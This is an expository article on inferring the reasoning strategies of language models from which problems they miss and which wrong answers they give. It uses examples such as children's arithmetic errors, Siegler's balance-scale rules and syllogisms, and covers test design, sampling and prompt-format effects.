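# Diagnosing the reasoning strategies of language models from their errors and from which problems they find hard

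## Strategies, error patterns and the question of diagnosis

Diagnosing a reasoning strategy means inferring the procedure a respondent used from its answers to a set of problems. Psychologists developed the method by studying schoolchildren and adults. Researchers now use it on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, where it can help determine whether a model that solves one problem has a procedure that will also solve the next, or a shortcut that happened to work on that problem. The method relies on which problems a respondent misses and which wrong answers it gives, information that a total score leaves out.

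Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues (1980), in *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests*, tested 127 eighth graders who had just had three weeks of lessons on arithmetic with negative numbers. One pupil scored 7 on a block of 16 problems, getting all seven additions right and all nine subtractions wrong. The class had learned to turn a subtraction into an addition and then reverse the sign of the second number. This pupil left out the reversal, so 8 − 6 became 8 + 6. A classmate who knew the correct rules but carelessly missed nine problems scattered over the block would also score 7. A teacher who sees the answers can predict exactly what the first pupil will write for the next subtraction, but can predict only roughly how many answers the careless classmate will get wrong.

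A second real pupil in the same class scored 8. This pupil converted subtractions correctly, but then always added the sizes of the two numbers and gave the result the sign of the larger one. The two rules give these answers:

| Problem | Correct answer | First pupil's rule | Second pupil's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −14 + −5 | −19 | −19 | −19 |
| −6 + 4 | −2 | −2 | −10 |
| 8 − 6 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 − 11 | −9 | 13 | −13 |
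| 9 − (−7) | 16 | 2 | 16 |

An *item* is one problem as presented to the respondent, including its wording and answer options. A *strategy* is a procedure that maps each item to an answer, or to probabilities over answers. A *general procedure*, or algorithm, is a strategy that gives the right answer on every problem of a given kind, apart from occasional slips. A *heuristic* uses only some features of a problem, so it is right on some problems and predictably wrong on others. Both pupils' rules are heuristics, since the first ignores the difference between plus and minus and the second ignores whether the two numbers have the same sign. The *error pattern* is the record of which items a respondent gets wrong and which wrong answers it gives.

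A *conflict item* is one on which two candidate strategies lead to different answers. The sum −14 + −5 does not distinguish the pupils, and neither does 8 − 6, where two different mistakes both give 14. The problem 2 − 11 does distinguish them, but only if the marker looks at the answers themselves, because both would be marked wrong. Right answers can also mislead. Tatsuoka and colleagues found that for some pupils a wrong rule accounted for the correct answer on as many as 27 of the 64 items in the full test.

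Brown and VanLehn's *Repair Theory* (1980) distinguishes systematic from careless errors in a way that is still useful. A child's errors are systematic if some procedure exists that produces them. Such a procedure predicts both which problems the child will miss and the digits of the wrong answers. Brown and VanLehn accepted a diagnosis only when the procedure generated the child's answers to an entire test. This strict standard makes a coincidental match unlikely. They treated all other errors as slips, actions the child did not intend.

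### What a diagnosis describes

A diagnosis of this sort describes how a respondent's answers relate to the problems, but it doesn't establish how the respondent carries out the procedure. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, explain this distinction using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: the problem a system solves, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical machinery that runs them. They list error patterns among the evidence about the algorithm, but this evidence is limited because two different algorithms can give the same answer to every input.

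Small neural networks can reach the same answers by different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, in which 8 + 6 is 2. Some networks turn each number into an angle and add the angles. Others with a similar structure use a different calculation, often running several imperfect copies of it in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later proposed a single, more abstract algorithm behind both, so the number of algorithms depends on how much detail the description includes.

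Examining a network's internal states does not always show which algorithm it uses either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested two incompatible algorithms against its internal states, and both fitted perfectly. In statistical terms, the explanation was not *identifiable*, meaning that no amount of such data would single it out.

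A claim that a model follows a strategy is therefore a claim about the answers it will give, including answers to items nobody has tried yet. It is narrower than a claim about mechanism, and anyone can test it on a commercial model whose internal workings the company keeps private.

### Syllogisms

Much of the work on language models uses syllogisms, the short arguments that Aristotle catalogued. A syllogism has two premises, each linking two terms with one of four quantifiers (*all*, *some*, *no* or *some … not*). The premises share one term, and the question is what they imply about the other two. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) give an example with the premises "all bakers are artists" and "some bakers are chemists". The bakers who are chemists must also be artists, so some artists are chemists.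 The argument is valid because the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) uses the premises "no dogs are cats" and "no canines are cats". No conclusion about how dogs relate to canines follows from these premises, even though the tempting one, "some dogs are canines", is true. The premises would hold if dogs and canines had no member in common, which rules out any conclusion with *all* or *some*. They would also hold if dogs and canines were exactly the same animals, which rules out *no* and *some … not*.

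The *form* of a syllogism is its quantifiers and the order of its terms, regardless of the words used. Each premise can take four quantifiers and two orders, which makes eight premises and 64 pairs. By the usual count in psychology, at least one conclusion follows from 27 of the 64 pairs, and none follows from the other 37. This count allows conclusions in either order (about artists and chemists, or about chemists and artists) and assumes that every term has at least one member, which logicians call existential import. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) counts premises together with a stated conclusion, and gives 24 valid forms with this assumption (traditional logic) and 15 without it (modern logic).

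There are only 64 forms, so a researcher can test all of them and compare the results with decades of human answers collected by psychologists. People find some forms far harder than others. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) cites a review of six studies in which 90% of answers were right for premises of the form "all bakers are artists, some chemists are bakers", but only 1% were right for "all bakers are artists, no chemists are bakers". (The correct conclusion for the second pair is that some artists are not chemists.) A *difficulty profile* is a list of accuracies, one for each item or item type, for one respondent or a group.

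A low figure in the profile is more informative when the wrong answers agree. Given "no artists are bakers, all bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists. In the data that Eisape and colleagues used, from 139 people choosing among eight conclusions and "nothing follows", only 3% of responses were the correct one, that some chemists are not artists. A simple heuristic, choosing a "no" conclusion whenever a premise contains "no", would account for the common error. The same heuristic gives a valid conclusion for "no artists are bakers, all chemists are bakers". Reversing the terms in the second premise turns this into a conflict item, where the heuristic's answer is no longer valid.

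### How a language model answers

Given a text, called the prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. An answer is therefore a sample, and the same question can get a different answer next time. A respondent's *response distribution* on an item is the probability of each possible answer. Eisape and colleagues estimated it by drawing 30 responses to every problem.

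A model can answer immediately or write out some reasoning first, in which case its answer also depends on that text. On one set of syllogisms, Bertolazzi and colleagues (2025) found that a Qwen2.5 model judged validity correctly 81.6% of the time when it answered immediately and 94.6% when the prompt asked for reasoning first. A diagnosis therefore applies to a model under a particular prompt and settings.

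Models also differ in training, and the literature distinguishes three main kinds. A *base model* has learned mainly to predict the next token in a very large body of text. An *instruction-tuned model* has been trained further on examples of requests and good responses, and then usually on human preferences. A *reasoning-trained model* has learned, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before it answers. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that earn a high score. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the two usual sources of that score, a second model that imitates human preferences and an automatic check against a known answer.

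*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes all three kinds of model, trained from the same base model. The Instruct version responds directly, the Think version first writes a reasoning trace, and an experimental version went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Researchers can use such families to compare kinds of training while keeping the base model the same. The word "base" needs some care, however, because the developers deliberately mixed instructions and reasoning traces into the later part of that model's training.

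The kind of model matters for diagnosis because it can change the error pattern for reasons that have little to do with logic. A base model may continue the text instead of answering. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) had to use the instruction-tuned version of a small Llama model because the base version did not follow instructions reliably. In the 2024 study by Bertolazzi and colleagues, instruction tuning made models better at recognising when no conclusion follows but worse at drawing valid conclusions. Earlier training can also affect errors in ways that no theory of reasoning would predict. Ku and colleagues recount a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text.

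Like the two pupils, models can have similar scores but different error patterns. In the 2025 syllogism data, the Qwen2.5 model, answering at once, scored 81.6%, and a much smaller model from Google's Gemma 3 family scored 81.0%. Their accuracies were almost identical on arguments with true conclusions. On arguments with false conclusions, the Qwen model was right on 98% of the invalid ones but only 61% of the valid ones, while the Gemma model was right on 83% and 72%. The Qwen model was more inclined to call an argument invalid because its conclusion was false.

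### Slips and systematic errors in models

Researchers can look for slips by sampling a model's answer to the same question many times. Psychologists can rarely do this with people, because a person remembers the question. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) classes an error as self-consistent when 15 further samples all repeat the same wrong answer, and as inconsistent otherwise. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide a model's error into bias, the tendency to settle on a particular wrong answer, and variance, the scatter around the model's typical answer. They call the share of error that comes from variance error-incoherence. They found that on the hardest questions this share tended to stay level or rise as models grew larger, though the trend was noisy.

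Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, dispute what that number means. For a single multiple-choice question, they show, it comes close to

(1 − *m*) / (1 − *g*),

where *m* is the share of samples that give the model's most common answer and *g* the share that give the right one. A model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1, the maximum. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine, and is right once, scores 0.125. The ratio can therefore climb as a model improves, even while its answers become steadier. Four other measures, such as how often two samples disagree, fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family that Graham and colleagues re-examined.

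Whether the objection matters for diagnosis depends partly on the question being asked. The first model's single error is a slip, and a value of 1 records that correctly, but it does not measure how rare slips are. Resampling one item also cannot reveal a strategy, because a strategy is visible only across items. A respondent that follows a heuristic without slips repeats its errors on every item where the heuristic fails and makes none elsewhere.

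Wrong answers that several models share are also a clue to their strategies. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) reports a spatial problem that only one of ten recent models solved, and that model ranked fourth overall. Six of the nine wrong answers were the same phrase, the answer one gets by ignoring a change that the question introduces. Nine independent mistakes would be unlikely to agree this often, so a shared shortcut is the more likely explanation, although one problem cannot establish it.

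### The steps of a diagnosis

Three additions from Tatsuoka and colleagues show the whole sequence. A pupil writes −5 + 6 = 11, then 7 + −9 = 16, then −3 + −4 = 7.

The first step is to state the candidate strategies precisely enough that each one yields an answer to every item. Here, combining three ways of finding the size of the answer with six ways of choosing its sign gives 18 strategies. Diagnosis can only identify strategies that are on the list. Tatsuoka and colleagues saw that pupils taught by a different method made different kinds of error, and a list borrowed from human psychology may likewise omit the strategies a language model uses.

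The next step is to choose items on which the candidates disagree. The psychologist Robert Siegler made this step systematic in his work on the rules children use to judge a balance scale. In the arithmetic example, three of the 18 candidates are consistent with the first answer. On the second item, one of those three predicts 16 and the other two predict −16.

The third step is to collect the answers under the same conditions for every item. For a language model, this means holding fixed the prompt, the number of samples and whether the model writes out its reasoning.

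Researchers then compare the candidate strategies with the answers. The pupil's second answer rules out all but one, which is to add the sizes and always write a plus. Elimination works only if the respondent never slips and never changes strategy, because a single stray answer rules out the true candidate. When pupils switched rules between items, Tatsuoka and colleagues recorded a zero and made no diagnosis. A language model samples its answers from a probability distribution, so researchers need statistical models that give each strategy an error rate and allow a respondent to mix strategies.

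The last step is to check the result against answers that were not used in the fitting. The surviving rule predicts 7 for the third sum, and the pupil wrote 7. A *recovery test* checks the method itself by applying it to respondents whose strategies are already known, such as simulated ones, and counting how often it identifies the right strategy.

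## Choosing problems on which strategies give different answers

The pupil's second sum happened to distinguish between the rules that were still possible after the first. A researcher can choose such problems on purpose by working out beforehand what answer each rule would give. Robert Siegler did this in 1976 and 1981 with the balance scale, a task that Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget had used in the 1950s to study children's reasoning.

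### The balance scale task

The scale is a beam resting on a central fulcrum, with evenly spaced pegs along each arm. The experimenter holds the beam still, puts a few identical weights on one peg on each side, and asks the child which side will go down or whether the beam will stay level. McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, note that the beam stayed fixed throughout Siegler's test, so children got no feedback. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the fulcrum. The side with the larger product, called torque, goes down.

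Siegler proposed that children follow one of four rules:

1. *Weight only* (Rule I). Compare the weights. The side with more goes down, and equal weights balance.
2. *Weight first* (Rule II). Compare the weights. If they differ, the side with more goes down. If they are equal, the side with the greater distance goes down, and equal distances balance.
3. *Muddle through* (Rule III). Compare both weight and distance. If one side has more weight and the other has more distance, guess. Otherwise answer as in Rule II.
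4. *Torque* (Rule IV). Do the same as in Rule III, but instead of guessing, multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the products.

Siegler then sorted problems into six types. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) lists the percentage of correct answers that each rule predicts. In the examples below, "4 at 2" means four weights on the second peg from the fulcrum, and the left side is listed first.

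| Problem type | Example | Weight only | Weight first | Muddle through | Torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 at 2, 3 at 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight | 4 at 2, 2 at 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance | 3 at 2, 3 at 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict-weight (heavier side falls) | 4 at 2, 2 at 3 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-distance (farther side falls) | 3 at 2, 2 at 4 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
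| Conflict-balance (beam stays level) | 2 at 3, 3 at 2 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

The 33% assumes that a child who muddles through picks one of the three answers at random. Siegler's test had 24 problems, four of each type. On average, a weight-only child would get 12 right. A weight-first child and a muddling child would each average 16, even though these two answer the conflict problems quite differently.

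On conflict-weight problems, children with a simpler rule should beat children with a more advanced one. A weight-only child gets them all right, while a child who has learned that distance matters, but not how to combine it with weight, falls to 33%. A plain ability score cannot predict this. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, score children with a standard model in which the probability that a child answers an item correctly is

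e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)),

where θ is the child's ability and δ the item's difficulty. A higher θ raises the probability on every item, so the model never expects a more able child to do worse on any of them.

Children's answers do show the reversal. Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, describe a study of 314 children aged 6 to 10 whose scores on conflict-weight problems correlated negatively with their scores on the other types. Schmidt and Ling (1996), in *A Decision-Tree Model of Balance Scale Development*, call the pattern U-shaped because accuracy starts high, falls and later recovers. *U-Shaped development of Newtonian concepts* (2010) notes that moving to a better rule lowers accuracy at two points on this task. For instance, a child who stops guessing and starts comparing weights should drop from 33% to 0% accuracy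 on distance problems.

Siegler counted a child as using a rule if at least 21 of the child's 24 answers matched it, and about 90% of the children met this standard for one of the four rules. A child who guessed on every problem would meet it for the weight-only rule about once in 16 million tests, so chance matches are not a serious concern. The cut-off is arbitrary, as *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997) points out, and later researchers replaced it with statistical models.

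### Checking a design before collecting data

Siegler's four rules leave out a plausible strategy. Some children add the number of weights to the distance on each side and expect the side with the larger sum to go down. *A Symbolic Model of Cognitive Transition* (Schmidt and Ling, 1996) uses a scale with five pegs and up to five weights on each side, which allows 625 problems. Weight and distance conflict in 200 of them. Addition gives the right answer on 148 of those 200 and on all 425 others, so a child who adds would score 92% on the full set. If the test problems were drawn at random, a researcher could easily mistake that child for one who understands torque but makes a few slips.

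A researcher can catch this problem before testing anyone, by writing down each strategy's answer to every item and comparing the columns:

| Left side | Right side | Weight only | Weight first | Addition | Torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 at 2 | 3 at 4 | level | right | right | right |
| 4 at 2 | 2 at 3 | left | left | left | left |
| 3 at 2 | 2 at 4 | left | left | right | right |
| 2 at 3 | 3 at 2 | right | right | level | level |
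| 3 at 2 | 1 at 5 | left | left | right | left |
| 2 at 3 | 5 at 1 | right | right | right | left |
| 4 at 1 | 2 at 2 | left | left | left | level |

The addition and torque columns are identical on the first four problems, so answers to those problems cannot show which of the two rules respondents were following, however many respondents there are. The two rules give different answers on the last three problems. For example, with three weights at distance 2 on the left and one weight at distance 5 on the right, the left side has the smaller sum (5 against 6) but the larger torque (6 against 5).

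Only the first problem in the table separates the weight only rule from the weight first rule, so one slip there would produce the wrong diagnosis. Siegler's test had four such problems, which is better but still few. A child who answered "level" on two of them and correctly on the other two would be two answers away from each rule and would meet the cut-off for both.

The candidate strategies should include ways of answering that involve no reasoning about the scale. If each side goes down equally often in Siegler's 24 problems, a child who guesses, a child who always says "level" and a child who always says "left" would all score 8 on average. Their profiles across problem types would differ, since the child who always says "level" would get every balance and conflict-balance problem right and every other problem wrong. Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a syllogism is valid, need the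 same precaution. If 80% of the arguments in a test are valid, a respondent who always says yes scores 80%.

Easy problems help distinguish strategies, even though most of the rules give the same answer on them. A child who thinks that extra distance always makes up exactly for missing weight will say "level" on every conflict problem, and so will a child who says "level" to everything. Their answers differ only on the easy weight and distance problems, where the two sides differ in weight alone or in distance alone.

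The answer options also affect what a test can reveal. In *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam (Online Edition)*, Filion and Sirois (2021) asked 20 children aged 4 and 5 what each arm of the beam would do, instead of offering the usual three answers. Nine children gave at least one impossible answer, most often that both arms would go down. Twelve of the 20 had scores closest to guessing. A test with three options would have hidden the impossible answers, so some of what looks like guessing in older studies may be a misunderstanding of how the beam moves.

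Problems of the same type can differ in difficulty. According to Schmidt and Ling, children did better when the torques on the two sides were further apart, so a test made of such problems placed many of the same children at a more advanced stage. Schapiro and McClelland take this as a sign that children weigh the two dimensions by degrees instead of following rules. Defenders of rules reply that the effect appears only when the differences are extreme. In either case, a test should include small and large torque differences within each type, except the balance types, where the difference is always zero.

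### Turning the task into text

A language model that reads text gets the problem as a description, such as "Left: 3 weights on peg 2. Right: 1 weight on peg 5," so it can't make a mistake by misreading a picture. Some models that accept images misjudged the distances in a picture of a lever when answering a question from *PhysicsMind* (2026). A model that misreads a picture can apply the right rule and still get the answer wrong.

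But text makes a new shortcut available. A child looking at the scale has to notice that distance matters, whereas the description puts the two relevant numbers next to each other. A model that multiplied neighbouring numbers and compared the products would get every problem in both tables right. The list of candidate strategies should therefore include "multiply the printed numbers", and the test should include problems on which that strategy and the torque rule give different answers.

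One way to build such items is to number the pegs from the outer end of each arm. With five pegs on each arm, peg 2 is four steps from the fulcrum and peg 4 is two. Three weights on peg 2 have a torque of 12, and two weights on peg 4 have a torque of 4, so the side with three weights goes down. Multiplying the number of weights by the printed peg number gives 6 and 8 instead, which leads to the wrong answer that the side with two weights goes down.

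The other new difficulty is *item contamination*, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. A model that had memorised the published balance problems would match the torque rule on all of them without being able to solve a new one. Learning the torque rule from a physics textbook is different, because the rule also works on new problems. The risk is greatest for famous tasks. Dhole (2026), in *BabyReasoningBench*, points out that books and websites discuss the Sally–Anne test at length. In that test, a child has to say where Sally will look for an object that someone moved while she was away.

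### Generating fresh items

Some researchers avoid contamination by inventing a task. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) asked people and models to choose unusual substitutes for tools, such as a table tennis racket for digging a hole. For a task like the balance scale, generating new items from a template is enough. The template fixes the wording and leaves gaps for the numbers. A program fills the gaps, works out each strategy's answer and keeps the combinations that fit the study's design. With up to 20 weights and 20 pegs on each side, there are 160,000 possible problems. Templates can also come from a psychological theory that predicts human mistakes, such as the erotetic theory, which treats reasoning as an attempt to answer questions.

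If a model does much better on published problems than on new ones of the same type and size, memorisation is the likely reason.

The types of problem should match in everything except the features that the strategies use. If the conflict problems had larger numbers than the simple ones, lower accuracy on them might reflect harder multiplication. *The Flip Test* (2026), which tests video models, uses closely matched pairs of scenes. In one pair, two equal cubes sit on a seesaw, and the only difference is whether the red cube is nearer to the pivot than the blue one or farther away, which reverses the correct answer. A text version can also reverse the answer by changing only one number.

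Problems need careful wording because small changes can have large effects. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested two families of models on stories about characters with false beliefs, similar to the Sally–Anne test. Accuracy depended strongly on details such as whether the question used the verb "thinks". If such a verb appeared in only one type of item, its effect would look like part of a strategy.

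The length of the answer options can also affect which one counts as a model's answer. Dhole used the option to which the model gave the highest probability. An option's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token tends to lower it, and longer options are at a disadvantage regardless of their meaning. Dhole kept the options similar in length where possible. For balance scale problems, "left", "right" and "level" would be safer than mixing "left" with "the beam stays level".

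### Developmental tasks already given to language models

Several groups have tested language models on tasks from developmental psychology, but they mostly report scores rather than strategies. BabyReasoningBench covers 19 such tasks with 11 questions each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, and Dhole checked them by hand. The two models tested were small and had been trained on 10 million and 100 million words of text, including speech addressed to children.

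Their average scores were nearly the same, 52% and 54%, but they did well on different tasks. The model with more training data did better on simple physical causes (11 right out of 11, against 7) and much worse on syllogisms with make-believe premises such as "all bears fly" (1 right, against 7). The drop on syllogisms could be a U-shape like the one on the balance scale, but a model that ignored the premises and answered from facts about real bears would also fail in a predictable way. Dhole reports only accuracy for each task, which can't show why the score dropped. The same questions could be used to diagnose the models' strategies if researchers listed the answer each candidate strategy predicts for each question and recorded which option the models chose.

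Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *CogLM*, went further in the direction of a single score. They gave older models 1,220 questions based on Piaget's stages of development and converted the results into a "cognitive age", which came out at 20 years for GPT-4. Before converting, they corrected accuracy for guessing. For questions with *k* options, the corrected value is

(accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

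A guesser scores 0 on average, and Wang and colleagues interpret a negative score as a clear lack of the ability being tested. The balance scale shows how this interpretation can mislead. On distance problems, a child who considers only weight has an accuracy of 0, which the formula converts to −50%. The child scores below a guesser despite using a rule that solves half of Siegler's test.

Very low scores may be the most informative. *CogToM* (2026) arranged tasks about other people's thoughts and feelings in the order children master them. An older model, Qwen-7B-Chat, scored 5% on the earliest task and 71% on the latest, roughly the reverse of the order in children. Guessing among a few options would give well over 5%, so some heuristic probably produced the wrong answers, although the accuracies do not show which one.

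Tan and colleagues came closest to a diagnosis, because they looked at which wrong answers the models and children chose. They gave six tasks to models that accept images and compared the answers with those of 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. In mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about beliefs, the smallest models' answers were most like those of less able children, while larger models' answers were more like those of more able children. This resemblance does not identify a procedure that would predict a model's answer to a new question, and the children may have used several different strategies.

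## Collecting answers from a language model

Researchers who test a language model have to decide what counts as a respondent before they can say whose strategy they are estimating. A child who takes Siegler's test is one respondent and answers each problem once, but a language model can answer the same problem thousands of times under any number of prompts, and closely related models share much of its training.

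### Who counts as a respondent

The safest definition of a *respondent* is one version of a model under one prompt and one set of sampling settings. The version matters because companies update models without renaming them. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that GPT-4 may respond quite differently to the same prompt in March and in September. Each item should also go into a new conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.

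Sampling one respondent many times estimates that respondent's response distribution, but it is not equivalent to sampling many different respondents. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked a Llama 3.3 model 300 times to name one flight destination and got only two different answers. When asked once for a whole distribution, the same model listed 35 destinations.

A second design gives one model many prompts and treats its answers under each prompt as those of a separate respondent. This shows whether the model keeps using a strategy when the wording changes. But the researcher chose the prompts, so finding a heuristic under six of ten prompts doesn't mean it has a 60% chance of appearing in ordinary use.

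The third design treats many models as a population. Methods that sort respondents into groups need this design because they require dozens or hundreds of respondents. They also assume that respondents are independent, which language models are not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

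Removing close relatives from the sample would reduce the problem without solving it. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on rough numerical estimates and found that their errors correlated at about 0.65 by robust measures. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than the others. When *n* respondents have errors that all correlate at *r*, their average is only as precise as the average of

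*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent respondents. For 15 models and a correlation of 0.65, that is about 1.5.

Shared errors can point to a shared heuristic, but they do not show how common that heuristic is among models. If 10 of the 40 models in a sample are versions of one Llama model, that model's heuristic will appear to be used by a quarter of all models.

Models can also differ in ways unrelated to the trait or strategy under study. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire in which some items reverse the meaning of others. People who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool", but models that agreed with one tended to agree with the other. A general tendency towards one end of the scale accounted for 81–90% of the variation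 between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people.

The same thing can happen with syllogisms. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) asked 14 models whether the conclusions of 160 arguments followed. Their figures imply that one Gemma 3 model accepted 93% of the valid arguments and about 54% of the invalid ones, while a small Llama 3.2 model accepted 16% of the valid arguments and 2% of the invalid ones. A method for grouping these models might mostly sort them by how readily they accept arguments.

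### How the format changes the answer

Eisape and colleagues compared three ways of getting syllogism answers from PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023, using versions without instruction tuning. In the first method, they listed the eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows" in random order in the prompt and asked the model to think step by step. A program then searched the generated text for one of the nine phrases.

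The second method generated no text. It scored each of the nine phrases by

log P(phrase | prompt) − log P(phrase | no prompt),

and took the highest score as the answer. The subtraction keeps a phrase from winning merely because it is short or common.

In the third method, the researchers presented the eight conclusions one at a time and compared the scores of the words "valid" and "invalid" in the same way. They took the conclusion with the highest probability of being valid as the model's answer. If none passed 50%, they recorded "nothing follows".

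| Method | How "nothing follows" arises | Accuracy on the 27 forms with a conclusion | "Nothing follows" on the other 37 forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The model writes the phrase | Highest | Close to 0% |
| Multiple choice by probability | The phrase gets the highest score | Lowest | Rare |
| Validity judgements | The model rejects all eight conclusions | In between | A substantial share |

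A researcher who used only the first method might infer that these models have a strategy of always drawing some conclusion. But with the third method, which did not require them to produce the phrase "nothing follows", the models could often reject every conclusion. This method also gave the closest match to human answers.

Part of the difference may come from the scoring. The program discarded any reply that did not contain one of the nine phrases exactly, so a reply ending "no conclusion can be drawn" would not have counted. Eisape and colleagues also wrote a prompt that emphasized "nothing follows" more, but they reported accuracy with it only for the 27 forms where that answer is wrong.

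A model asked to judge validity could call every conclusion invalid and still be right on all 37 forms with no valid conclusion, which make up 58% of the full set. The 50% threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. In a test of logic problems, *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) found that asking for "true" or "false" instead of "yes" or "no" shifted the probabilities by about 0.1 without changing their ranking. A shift of that size could move a conclusion across the threshold.

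Even the wording of the last option can affect accuracy. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted* (2025) gave GPT-3.5, now an old model, arithmetic problems with five options, the last of which was a catch-all and always correct. Accuracy was 17% when that option was "something else" and 32% when it was "none of the above".

No format is best for every model. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on pairs of sentences that differed only in which word was stressed. For small models, comparing the probabilities of the two sentences gave more correct answers than asking the model which was better, but for some larger models, asking worked much better. Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce stressed words unprompted, so the probabilities partly reflect how unusual the text looks.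 A study that compares small and large models in a single format may therefore attribute a difference in their results to strategy when it arises because the format works better for some models than for others.

### Answers with and without written reasoning

Writing out reasoning can change how a model interprets the problem. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to the same models with reasoning switched off and on, to study how they interpret words such as *some*. In conversation, "some students passed" suggests that not all of them did, but read literally, it is also true if everyone passed. In 30 of 40 open models, reasoning led the model to read at least one of the words *some* and *or* more literally. GPT-5 showed the same shift when it reasoned for longer, while DeepSeek-V4 shifted the other way on *some*.

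This difference changes which conclusions follow from a syllogism's premises. Take "all bakers are artists, some bakers are chemists". If *some* means "some but not all", then some bakers are not chemists, and because those bakers are artists, some artists are not chemists. That conclusion does not follow on the logical reading. A model could make this error consistently when it answers at once and never make it after reasoning. Pooling the two sets of answers would then suggest that the model mixes strategies, although it does not do so in either condition.

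The length of the reasoning also affects the answers. Compared with no reasoning, one Qwen3 model chose the "not all" reading 37 percentage points more often when Kou and colleagues stopped it after 128 tokens, but 28 points less often when they let it finish. A diagnosis made under a length limit, such as the 75 tokens that Eisape and colleagues allowed, therefore applies to the model under that limit.

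A model's written reasoning sometimes only justifies an answer it was already likely to give. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that the answer a model was likely to give beforehand influenced both the reasoning it wrote and how it used that reasoning. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), step-by-step answers to syllogisms often showed the same belief bias as direct answers. Researchers can check for this by comparing the errors in a model's direct and step-by-step answers item by item. If the model gives the same wrong answers to the same items, the reasoning has probably changed little.

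Reasoning can also leave out information that a direct answer uses. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) had models predict whether shoppers would respond to offers such as coupons. The models ranked shoppers less accurately in 12 of 13 comparisons when asked to give an explanation before answering, and the explanations often omitted the most informative fact about the shopper. Most of these models had extra training on shopping data, so the result may not apply to logic problems.

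### How many samples to draw

If a model gives a certain answer with probability *p*, the share of that answer in *n* independent samples has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 30 samples and a true rate of 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25 / 30), or about 0.09. The observed share will usually fall between 0.32 and 0.68, a range too wide to distinguish a model that guesses between two answers from one that gives the right answer 60% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 100 samples. Small samples can also miss rare answers, since an answer with a probability of 5% will not appear in 30 samples about a fifth of the time.

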